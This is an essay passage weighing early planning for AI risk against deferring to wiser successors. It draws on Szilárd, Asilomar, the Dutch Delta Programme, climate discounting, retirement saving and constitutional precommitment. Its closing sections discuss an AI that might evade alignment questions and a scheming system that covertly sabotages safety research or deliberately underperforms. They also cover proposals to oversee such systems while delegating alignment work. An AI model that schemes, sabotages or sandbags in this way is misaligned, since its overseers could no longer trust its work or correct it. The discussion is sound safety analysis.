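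In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think action premature until it was "too late to take any action." The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, and they also thought his proposed chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

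In December 1938, scientists in Germany discovered that uranium nuclei can split. When Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came for eight weeks. In March, Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which could sustain a chain reaction.

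By early April, Szilárd and his friends had won over several American laboratories and prominent British physicists. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work, had agreed. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. A mistaken press report had led them to think that American scientists had already announced the main result. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

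Szilárd tried again in 1940. He held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay one that described, in effect, how to make plutonium. That June the physicist Gregory Breit, who had discussed secrecy with Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, set up a committee to review American papers on fission before publication. Within weeks it controlled which ones were published. Breit shared sensitive papers with a limited group, much as Szilárd had proposed in 1935. The early effort had produced a plan and several supporters, but most physicists accepted the plan only when war made the danger obvious. Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

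It is hard to say how much this achieved. Weart thought that one withheld measurement, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, might have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable for a reactor and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Park, Herzele and Koeth argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) that the graphite available to the Germans was in fact unsuitable. By their corrected figures, its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 parts per million for the best American graphite. Knowing the American measurement would not have given the Germans purer graphite, but it might have led them to look for some.

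Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that they probably slowed the German project somewhat, on average over the ways things might have gone. This may have made little difference, since the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that nuclear weapons were feasible. Roosevelt's government responded by setting up a committee, but Grace didn't think it caused the later acceleration of American work on the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) interprets her verdict on Szilárd as limited or ambiguous success at best.

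The case is therefore weak evidence that early effort works, but it clearly shows that a chance to act can expire. The French published their results between February and April 1939. After that, more knowledge would not have made it possible to keep those results secret, although Breit's committee could still protect later discoveries.

### Asilomar

Scientists had much less notice of the danger they discussed at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces the concern to 1972, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium. When another scientist objected that this might be dangerous, Berg consulted colleagues and stopped.

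The following year, new techniques made such experiments far easier. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to suspend some of them. All the scientists complied, though some disagreed. The conference then replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and continued to prohibit a few. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

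The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known this. The pause delayed some promising research. The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thought that the concern about engineered organisms had probably drawn attention away from natural bioweapons. But laboratories became safer. Many researchers had come from other fields and had never learned to handle microorganisms properly.

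Grace also asked whether the rules would have been enough if the danger had been real. Suppose a harmful organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures solve half the problem if each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. Partial safety measures for AI have the same limitation when a single failure could be final, unless people can use the extra time to find something better.

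At Asilomar, which people sometimes cite as a success for planning ahead, participants planned for experiments that scientists could already do. Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. He knew of nobody who had predicted the new techniques, and Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for them years in advance. An earlier conference on tumour viruses had helped to raise concern, as had a growing literature on bioethics. The case gives some support to waiting, because capable people recognised a new danger and organised a response within about three years.

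They also had advantages that AI researchers may not have. The field was small, and one body controlled most of its funding. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, partly because of commercial pressure. Although the participants responded late, they acted before anyone had been hurt.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including these two. AI Impacts points out that if successful early efforts against novel risks are rare, that could be because early efforts usually fail or because people seldom make them. Only frequent failure would be grounds for pessimism about AI safety.

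### The Englishman of 1780

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave a reason to expect early planning to fail. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well in a way that will still matter today. Industrialisation would change the world enormously, but it isn't clear that he could have done much about it. Garfinkel drew the same lesson from electricity and the wheel. To influence the distant future, a person has to find something whose outcome is still undecided and will last, and know which outcome would be better.

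Garfinkel's doubts about lock-in are a serious problem for attempts to set precedents. He thought that very few past decisions had locked in an outcome for centuries, and that people could rarely have predicted which outcomes would be good. He also thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would make a truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was rapid. A space agreement negotiated in 2027, for example, might prove irrelevant or protect the wrong thing.

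But his standard is much higher than the case against waiting needs. If the Englishman had persuaded some mill owners to guard their machines, fewer workers would have lost fingers, whether or not anyone could detect the effect in 2018. A precedent on AI doesn't have to last centuries either. If superintelligence arrives within ten years, a rule that lasts twenty will be in force when it matters most.

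The comparison with the Englishman is also weakest for the danger that most worries people about AI. He had no particular catastrophe to prevent. If a misaligned superintelligence could end humanity, preventing that would have a lasting effect, and seeing that the effect was good would take little foresight. Garfinkel considered this possibility and found the published arguments for it inconclusive, partly because many assumed something like foom. His objection to early safety work is therefore mostly a doubt about whether the danger is real, and that doubt would still need to be resolved in time even if our successors had better judgement.

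Unlike the Englishman, Szilárd had also identified a mechanism, a weapon it might lead to and information he wanted to keep from particular governments. AI safety researchers are somewhere between the two. They can study current systems and describe specific failures, but they don't know which of these failures a superintelligence would share.

Garfinkel didn't conclude that people should wait. He called AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above" most other areas to work in, because there were plausible ways to help and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on the long-term problems. He wanted more of those people to examine whether the arguments about AI risk were any good.

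## How people and states plan for a wiser future

A 25-year-old usually expects to have better judgement at 60, but still studies and saves for retirement. Governments similarly promise pensions to workers who have just left school, build flood defences that better-equipped engineers will maintain, and write constitutions for citizens who will have seen how those constitutions work in practice.

The prospect of wiser successors doesn't make planning pointless. Hardly anyone thinks a 25-year-old should leave retirement planning to her older self, even though her older self will understand money much better. At 60, she can only work with the savings, health, qualifications and debts that her younger self leaves her. Good judgement will help her choose among her remaining options, but it can't restore the ones she has lost.

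The comparison with retirement shows only that wiser successors do not by themselves make planning pointless. Planning for AI might still be pointless if it differs from planning for retirement in a way that matters.

### Saving from 25 or from 45

Suppose the 25-year-old wants $500,000 at 65, in today's money, and her savings earn 4 per cent a year after inflation. If she pays in the same amount at the end of each year for n years, that amount has to be

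500,000 × 0.04 / (1.04ⁿ − 1).

If she starts at 25, she has 40 years and needs to save about $5,260 a year. If she starts at 45, she has 20 years and needs to save about $16,790 a year, or 3.2 times as much. Her payments total about $210,000 if she starts early and $336,000 if she starts late. Even if savings earned nothing, starting late would double the yearly payment because she would have half as many years to save.

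With better judgement at 45, she might earn a higher return. But to reach the same sum by investing $5,260 a year, she would need a return of about 14 per cent a year after inflation for two decades, and very few professional investors have managed that.

A 25-year-old may have a good reason to put off saving if she expects to earn more later. If her income triples by 45, the larger payments she needs to make after starting late will take about the same share of it, and she will have had more to spend when she was poor. Economists who study saving over a lifetime often think that young people with rising incomes should save little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to her education, because a degree at 45 costs at least as much as one at 25 and leaves her far fewer years to use it. She might therefore sensibly delay much of her saving but not her degree.

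### The Dutch Delta Programme

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level. In 1953 a storm surge broke through dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. The engineer Johan van Veen had warned years earlier that many dikes were too low. The Dutch then built the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers they finished in 1997.

In 2010 the Dutch government began the Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods, water shortages and a changing climate. According to the programme's *The approach*, it is difficult and usually undesirable to specify every measure for the next 50 to 100 years, but the decades it took to build the Delta Works are a reason to prepare. Officials review their main decisions every six years. For the latest review, they set out to identify which decisions the country needs now, which can wait for the next review, and which can wait longer.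 Between reviews, a group of experts looks for new findings that might change the plan. Its warning that sea levels might be rising faster led to a research programme in 2019.

The second review ended in September 2026 and concluded that the country could not continue on its present course. The climate is changing faster than officials had foreseen, according to *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), on the programme's Dutch website. Officials want to start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier, a pair of huge gates that can close the shipping channel to Rotterdam during a storm. The country's storm barriers will reach the end of their working lives in the second half of this century, according to the site's summary of the programme for 2027.

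The officials have not yet decided what should replace the barrier, including whether the rivers should stay open to the sea, and are doing more research. Closing the connection could protect the area from floods and salt water, but would have large consequences for the port. According to Deltaprogramma (2026), the review also created an agenda for preparing large decisions that are not yet necessary or possible.

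Some of the early measures exist mainly to help later engineers. The review calls for setting aside land along the rivers soon, to leave room to widen them at bottlenecks. An engineer in 2070 may be able to design a much better flood defence than anyone can today, but if a town has built houses on the site by then, she will have to buy and demolish them first. Today's officials can keep the land empty without knowing what she will build. However, they have to give up other uses of it, which is a serious drawback in a crowded country with a shortage of homes.

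Other measures are ordinary direct work. The Dutch are strengthening dikes across the country and adding sand to the coast, aiming to give everyone behind the dikes a basic level of protection by 2050. Better techniques will probably appear after that, but people who live behind weak dikes need protection sooner.

The Dutch government takes a similar approach to other effects of climate change. In May 2026 it published a draft strategy in which each ministry set out options up to 2100. Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026) explains that when the country faces particular choices will depend on how fast the climate changes.

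Paying for all this is harder than planning it. The Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing. The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said this must rise to at least 2 per cent and that some damage would be unavoidable even then (DutchNews, 2026). Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* put the cost of measures under the national Delta Fund at about €40 billion up to 2050, of which €28 billion is available. The Dutch have therefore left part of the cost to their successors without settling how they will fund it.

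The Dutch programme can wait six years between reviews because the sea rises over decades. Governments could also sort decisions about AI by when they are needed, but they would have to do so far more often if AI advances at the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

### Nordhaus and Stern on richer descendants

Economists have argued for decades about how much one generation should do for better-off successors. The best-known dispute is over whether people today should pay to reduce climate damage for people in 2100 if those people will be several times as rich. Planning for successors who will be wiser rather than richer raises much the same question.

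The British economist Nicholas Stern led a review of the subject for his government in 2006 and called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, agreed that governments should act but thought that most of the effort should come later. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which a future benefit loses value in today's calculations. Both used the formula

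r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed, simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for time alone (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
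| Effect of being richer (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth per person (g) | about 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of avoiding $1,000 of damage in 100 years | $249 | $5 |

The last row applies each rate unchanged for a century. Nordhaus expected growth to slow and his discount rate to fall with it, so the real gap between him and Stern was smaller than fifty to one, though still large. When he put Stern's discounting assumptions into his own model, the best carbon tax for 2015 became about ten times as high.

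Stern saw no moral reason to care less about people because they are born later. He set δ above zero only because something might wipe out humanity before they are born. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people demand on their investments. If other investments earn 5.5 per cent, a society that spends its money on a climate project earning 2 per cent leaves its descendants poorer than if it had chosen those investments instead. Robin Hanson uses similar reasoning when he advises investing now and paying for AI safety later.

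Nordhaus still recommended an immediate carbon tax, fairly low at first and rising over time. Even on his assumptions, which made richer descendants a reason to do less now, some early action was worth its cost.

His argument also relies on the descendants being rich in the futures where the damage is worst. The economist Martin Weitzman objected that a small chance of catastrophic warming could dominate the calculation. People in a catastrophe might be much poorer than we are, so an extra dollar would be worth more to them than to us. The argument from wiser successors has a similar weakness, because if advanced AI goes badly enough, there may be no wise successors to put things right.

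Stern put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year, which comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century. He treated that figure as fixed because he assumed cutting emissions wouldn't change it. People who work on AI risk are trying to lower it. A higher chance of extinction makes distant benefits count for less, but it also makes work that lowers the chance more valuable.

### Unknown dates and changed minds

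Retirement is much easier to plan for than AI. People know roughly when they will retire, and they can learn from the many who already have. The person who saves will also spend the money, and she will still want food and a home at 70. Forecasts of superintelligence range from a few years to many decades, and nobody has lived through its arrival. The people who prepare for it may also have very different interests from whoever controls it.

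Not knowing the date is a reason to start earlier. If the 25-year-old might have to stop work at 45, she would need to save $16,790 a year from the start to be sure of having the full sum by then. She might settle for a smaller target, but not knowing the date would hardly be a reason to put off saving.

The lack of experience is a stronger reason to wait. A saver knows that money will be useful whatever she wants at 60, but a safety researcher is less sure which work will be useful, because of the nearsightedness Ord described.

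The later person may not want the same things. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He asks her to regard the man who wants the land back as someone else, a corrupted later self.

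The young socialist's older self will presumably know more about farming, law and money. The young man plans ahead because he expects his older self to use that knowledge to serve different values. If he expected to grow wiser and remain a socialist, he would have no reason to restrict his later choices.

He might be wrong to bind himself this way. By 50 he may have discovered that the gift would leave the peasants with debts they can't pay, or that a different scheme would help them more, and his wife has promised to refuse even then. At 25 he can't know whether he will want to change the plan because his ideals have been corrupted or because he has found a mistake in it, and the arrangement stops him in either case.

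People who write constitutions face the same difficulty. West Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, a few years after the Nazi dictatorship, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters did not trust every future majority to be wiser than they were. The United States Constitution used the same kind of device for a much worse purpose. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment of that clause.

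In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could choose its own. Madison replied that the living benefit from much that the dead have built, and that regular expiry would leave people unsure which laws and property rights would survive. Even under Jefferson's scheme, each generation would need a constitution until the next one took effect. Most countries have compromised on a constitution that later citizens can amend if enough of them agree.

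People who worry about AI have a reason to plan even if they don't doubt their successors' intelligence, because a later government, company or AI system might understand the situation perfectly and still want something terrible. But the people who write the rules today may be the ones with terrible values, as the slave-trade clause shows. Rules that stop anyone from seizing permanent control leave later people able to disagree, which makes them easier to defend than rules that lock in one generation's ideals.

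### Planning in ignorance

Some people think planning for a future nobody understands is worse than useless. In the Adam Smith Institute's *You can’t plan in the face of ignorance*, Tim Worstall responds to a call for governments to retrain workers, rebuild industry and redistribute wealth before AI takes people's jobs. He argues that nobody knows what people will want once machines have freed so much labour. Asking them doesn't help much, since people often say they want one thing and choose another. Businesses will have to try things and see what sells. A government that expands manufacturing now could move workers into the jobs that machines can do most easily.

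The case against planning for advanced AI risk now applies an older argument. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can collect it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge in detail, because predicting it would mean already having it. If AI systems are about to produce much new knowledge, long-range plans should become even less reliable.

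Plans based on confident forecasts have done serious harm. Around 1980 China began limiting many couples to one child, partly because of alarming long-range population projections, although the birth rate had already fallen by about half during the 1970s. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. China's population is now ageing rapidly, though demographers disagree about how much of this is due to the policy. Later governments, however well informed, cannot restore the missing births.

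Some of the past decade's planning for advanced AI may also have done more harm than good. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what might happen if other people controlled advanced AI. Critics argue that the company then sped up the race its founders had worried about.

Worstall's argument is convincing about retraining schemes. If a firm tries to sell something nobody wants, its owners lose money and other firms try something else. This trial and error works because most failures are small and people can learn from them. Worstall was writing about jobs, and it would be unfair to read him as recommending the same approach for an AI system whose failure might make further attempts impossible.

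The objection also applies more strongly to some plans than to others. A government that picks the jobs of 2040 has to predict them correctly, while one that keeps land beside a river free of houses needs to know very little about the flood defences of 2070. A law that specifies how developers must build a superintelligence would be close to the first kind of plan. Making sure that operators can shut down a data centre in an emergency is closer to the second, since it would be useful in many kinds of crisis. People who know very little about the future should prefer plans of the second kind and expect some of them to turn out to be unnecessary.

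### Retirement when AI might change everything

Some people reverse the argument that AI should be left to wiser successors, and would instead leave everything else to AI. The American journalist Kevin Drum made an early version of this case in his 2013 Mother Jones article *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?*, where he imagined a future in which computers had solved global warming by working out how to produce limitless clean energy. On this view, it is also pointless to worry about the distant finances of Social Security, the American state pension, because a society with such machines could easily support its old people. Drum later argued for having a backup plan.

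A backup plan is more important for climate change than for Social Security. If AI hasn't made everyone rich by the time the pension fund runs short, Congress can still fix the shortfall that year by raising taxes or cutting benefits, though either would hurt. If AI hasn't produced cheap clean energy by 2050, the carbon dioxide from the intervening years will already be in the air, and much of it will stay there for centuries.

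Elon Musk has applied the argument to personal savings. Late in 2025 he wrote that there would be no poverty in the future "and so no need to save money," according to IBTimes UK's *'No Need to Save Money'*. In January 2026 he told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. He expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2030, and everyone eventually to have an income that would buy whatever they wanted. On 29 October he repeated on X that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super-intelligent abundance," as quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future* (2026).

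Musk said in January that saving for retirement would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true," as Pavithran (2026) noted in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*. Most of the headlines left out that condition. But even if his prediction about intelligence came true, that wouldn't be enough to make saving irrelevant. A Fox News columnist pointed out in *Elon Musk says you can skip retirement savings* that technology would have to advance on schedule, the wealth would have to spread widely, and governments would have to adapt smoothly. A superintelligence could exist while a few thousand shareholders owned most of what it produced.

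In that future, savings might matter more than they do now. If machines do most of the work, wages may fall while the owners of machines get richer, leaving people who own shares much better off than people who have only their labour to sell. Worstall thinks this outcome unlikely, because the owners can profit only by selling to consumers, who would gain from cheap goods. Allison Schrager, in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), rejects Musk's advice even though she is optimistic about AI. Her shares in an index fund are partly a bet that AI will make Americans richer, so she can profit from the future Musk describes and still have savings if it doesn't happen.

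Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has also stopped saving for retirement, but for the opposite reason. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 50 per cent. He told Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, that he hasn't contributed to his pension account for a decade, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* contrasts his estimate of the risk with that of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who puts it at about 10 per cent.

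Together, Musk and Soares cover the two outcomes in the sceptic's argument that MacAskill and Moorhouse answered. If AI goes well, nobody will need savings, and if it goes badly, nobody will be alive to spend them. Someone certain that one or the other will happen has no reason to save. But the argument fails if there is a decent chance of anything in between, such as slow progress, or rapid progress whose benefits mostly go to other people. Danny Ray, a life-insurance specialist quoted in GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*, described savings as a buffer "in case the future turns out slower or messier than expected."

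Keeping the buffer costs money, but much less than being wrong without it. Suppose the woman who has been saving $5,260 a year since she was 25 hears Musk's advice at 40 and stops for ten years. If no age of abundance has arrived by 50, she is on course to be about $114,000 short of her $500,000 at 65. To make up the difference, she has to save about $10,900 a year from then on, roughly twice what she saved before. If abundance does arrive, stopping will have given her an extra $52,600 to spend in the last years before money stopped mattering.

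How much she should save depends on how likely she is to need the money. Suppose her life consists of equal periods of work and retirement, that she has no other income in retirement, and that doubling her spending is worth the same to her at any level. Leave interest aside. If p is the chance that she will need her savings, she does best to save the share s of her income that makes

ln(1 − s) + p ln(s)

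as large as possible, which is s = p/(1 + p). If she is certain to need the money, she should save half her income. At p = 0.5 she should still save a third, and at p = 0.1 about 9 per cent. Doubt about the future lowers the best rate of saving much more slowly than one might expect.

The model treats an empty retirement account as infinitely bad, so the best savings rate is always above zero. With a state pension, the best rate can be zero. If her pension is worth a fifth of her working income, the best rate becomes (p − 0.2)/(1 + p), which reaches zero when p falls to 0.2. Soares's decision could therefore be reasonable for someone with his forecast, especially if that person has other assets. With Hinton's 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and no expectation of universal wealth, she would have almost as much reason to save as her parents did.

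Neither Musk's forecast nor Soares's is a reason to stop planning for AI itself. If AI is powerful enough to make pensions irrelevant, whether it goes well matters more than almost anything else a person could plan for. Soares has stopped preparing for his old age, but he says he does everything he can to prevent the catastrophe and doesn't think it is inevitable.

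## Whether smarter minds can be trusted with the task

Parfit's young socialist expected to know more at 50 but feared he would want different things. Leaving AI risk to a smarter successor raises the same worry. The successor must know enough to solve the problem and must also use that knowledge for our purposes, but greater intelligence guarantees only the knowledge. A brilliant tax adviser, for example, can save her clients more money than a mediocre one, but she can also steal more without their noticing.

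Suppose that a successor who shares our aims does good worth b, that one who doesn't does harm worth h, and that both grow in proportion to its ability k. If p is the chance that it shares our aims, giving it the task is worth

k × [pb − (1 − p)h].

A higher k increases the expected gain or loss, but it never turns a bad bet into a good one. If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the bet is bad whenever p is below 90 per cent, however clever the successor is. Harm may also grow faster than the formula assumes, because people can stop a weak system with bad aims but may be unable to stop a strong one.

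If a future mind is the source of the risk, its intelligence is no reason to leave the risk to it. A misaligned superintelligence would know more about its own misalignment than anyone, but it would have no reason to fix it. People could still leave the problem to another successor, such as later generations or a weaker AI system, but they would need separate evidence that this successor could solve it and would want to.

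### Questions we can ask and questions we can't

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has imagined successors who would know far more than we do. In his scenario, people scan human brains, run them on computers and enlarge the resulting minds until each fills a 50-floor building. Perhaps ten million of these minds then spend a thousand years trying to understand everything humans have ever tried to understand. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to them.

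Concrete deference means expecting smarter future minds to answer our questions, such as how a higher minimum wage affects unemployment, which drugs work against which cancers, and perhaps how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. We don't know the answers, but we know roughly what an answer would look like. Sublime deference means expecting those minds to think in ways we can't, and to drop many of our questions or replace them with ones we cannot form. For example, someone in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected exorcism by now, but most of us no longer ask how to do it.

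Carlsmith expects later minds to overturn some of our ideas but not all of them, since people already know a lot and many of their concepts work well. For example, we still talk about rocks even though physicists have discovered what they consist of. He expects more upheaval in philosophy, especially about consciousness and population ethics, where he thinks people are still confused.

The two types of deference imply different priorities for current work. If later minds will answer our questions in the form we ask them now, many of those questions can wait, and the most useful preparation is to state them clearly and collect data. If later minds will instead replace our questions with different ones, detailed answers from today will mostly be wasted, and so will detailed instructions about what those minds should look for.

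Some work is useful whichever theory turns out to be right. Suppose that a woman in 1500 had seizures and her neighbours blamed a demon. A treatise on better exorcism would not help a modern neurologist, but a careful record of her seizures could, and protecting her from injury would have helped her whatever the cause. Sublime deference therefore weakens the case for trying to settle deep questions now, but not the case for keeping people alive, keeping records and avoiding irreversible choices.

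It also makes the successors harder to check. Suppose developers ask an advanced AI whether the next system is aligned, and it replies that "aligned" is a confused idea and that it now thinks in better terms. That could be a discovery or an evasion by a misaligned system. People who can't follow the new terms could tell which only if they already had good evidence that the AI was honest, gathered using concepts they do understand.

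### Leaving questions of value to a wiser process

Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, wants to leave questions of value to successors. He is responding to the objection that a small group of AI developers should not have so much control over humanity's fate, and he agrees that such a group must not directly decide how the future goes. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago, and that it would also be a tragedy if any modern society fixed its own. He would rather pass the question of what to do with the universe to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth.

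However, Soares argues that people must first make sure nobody destroys the world with AI and learn how to direct an advanced AI at all. In 2022 he described alignment research as still trying to learn how to point such a system "at anything." Under his plan, people could take as long as they needed over the rest once the danger had passed. The plan defers a great deal, but it makes early safety work more important, because a wiser process can make the deferred choices well only if it comes to exist while those choices are still open.

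He is optimistic about the later stage because people have solved many difficult scientific problems when they had time, and because he thinks anyone competent and sane enough to solve alignment would probably be willing to give up the power it brought. The second reason is weak. Executives or officials who did none of the research may control the first superintelligence, and even the researchers might change their minds once they had the power.

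Soares also expects that a small group will have to take some drastic step to end the danger. A commenter thought it risky to plan on this and suggested international agreement instead. Britain, for example, proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed the treaty in 1972. Another commenter replied that AI might go from matching the best scientists to far surpassing them in a year, or perhaps five, leaving very little time to build new institutions.

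Leaving values open also has a drawback. One reader who worried about locking in today's morals was troubled that future minds free to choose their own values would also be free to permit torture. Someone who shares that concern might want to settle one or two questions now and leave the rest open, much as West Germany's Basic Law did.

### Whether later minds will be better philosophers

A wiser process has to be good at philosophy, and greater intelligence might not be enough to make it so. Engineers can learn from a bad design when the bridge falls down, but nobody has a comparable test for a theory of consciousness. AI systems might therefore become superhuman engineers without getting any better than us at philosophy, and people could use the engineering to carry out a moral mistake on an enormous scale.

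In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2023) complained that almost nobody was working on this problem. He described the positions of four people he knew, mostly from private conversations. One expected the first aligned AI to gain a large lead, learn to run human minds on computers, and leave the philosophy to those minds. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and was fairly sure it would work. A third mostly worked on other things, and the fourth thought the problem important but was better suited to a different part of alignment. Four acquaintances are a small sample, but Dai concluded from their positions that humanity was far from having the problem under control.

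A commenter who was building a company replied that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, so building institutions and technology may improve philosophy more than thinking about it in isolation. The commenter also feared extinction within a few years and therefore prioritized government regulation and technical safety. If those gained more time, people could spend some of it on philosophy. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up by building a company. He added that he was a little more afraid of living in a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in a narrow technical sense than of everyone dying.

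The same commenter doubted that there was any right way to do philosophy. Another participant pointed out that this makes the problem harder to delegate. A smarter mind may be able to discover the correct theory of ethics if there is one. But if the answer depends on which ways of reasoning we would endorse, we have to decide that before we hand over the question, because being smarter doesn't determine whose standards an agent should use.

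The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is much more hopeful. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI systems could eventually be more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster, and should then make most high-stakes decisions. It adds that advice from such systems would not be enough, because people often ignore moral arguments, even ones they accept. The author guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the right theory, and that a world run without any moral theory would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If these guesses are right, people who stay in charge without following a moral theory will lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value.

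The same reasoning shows how much harm a mistake by the AI systems could do. According to one leading theory, a population is better the more total welfare it has, while according to another, an extra life is good only if it is happy enough. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, a future that is ideal on the first theory might be actively bad on the second. If powerful AI systems adopted the wrong theory, they would carry it out much more thoroughly than people would.

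For this reason the essay sets conditions for the handover. People should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives. The systems should have stable preferences but change their values when given good reasons, and they should first do well in less important work, such as running a company. Professional philosophers could judge whether the systems had become better at philosophy than the best humans. That last test is hard to interpret, because philosophers often agree about whether an argument is good but disagree about whether its conclusion is true. People would need to design and run all these tests before the handover.

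### Delegating the safety research

Some people now plan to delegate alignment itself to AI. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The company planned to use vast computing power to run many such researchers and align a superintelligence. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, but other researchers have continued to develop the idea. In October 2025 the company said it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, but that goal covered AI research in general. Such a system could run many safety experiments and still be unable to judge whether another system was safe.

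Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the main reason for automating alignment research, which is that human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up if AI systems start doing most of the work of making AI more capable. He therefore wants people to aim first for what Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would qualify, so building an alignment MVP is no harder than building one. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier, because much weaker systems might also qualify.

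People would still have to do a lot of work before they could trust the first such system. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they won't need major theoretical breakthroughs, just as engineers might build an AI that does physics without first advancing physics. But he expects them to need a great deal of experimental safety research of the kind they already do. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train a system on and few experts to correct it. People also have to build the tools and training methods for this job. Carlsmith warns that talk of passing the problem to AI could make people complacent about this work.

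He accepts that some of the effort could come too early. Researchers who struggle to automate a task with today's systems may waste months on something the next generation would make easy. That is a reason to postpone some attempts at automation, but not to postpone finding out whether a system can be trusted.

The main question is whether the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. A scheming system might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith thinks that the first systems able to do this research may not scheme, and that people may be able to detect and prevent scheming if they do. Failing that, people could try to have a system that might be scheming do research they can check thoroughly, while keeping it from doing anything dangerous. He finds this option frightening and would first look for a different plan.

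Ryan Greenblatt discusses a more complete handover in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. AI systems would do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing other dangers and deciding on strategy. He thinks doing this in a hurry is hugely risky, and would much prefer that people gained more time. But if they can't, he thinks it is probably the best strategy available.

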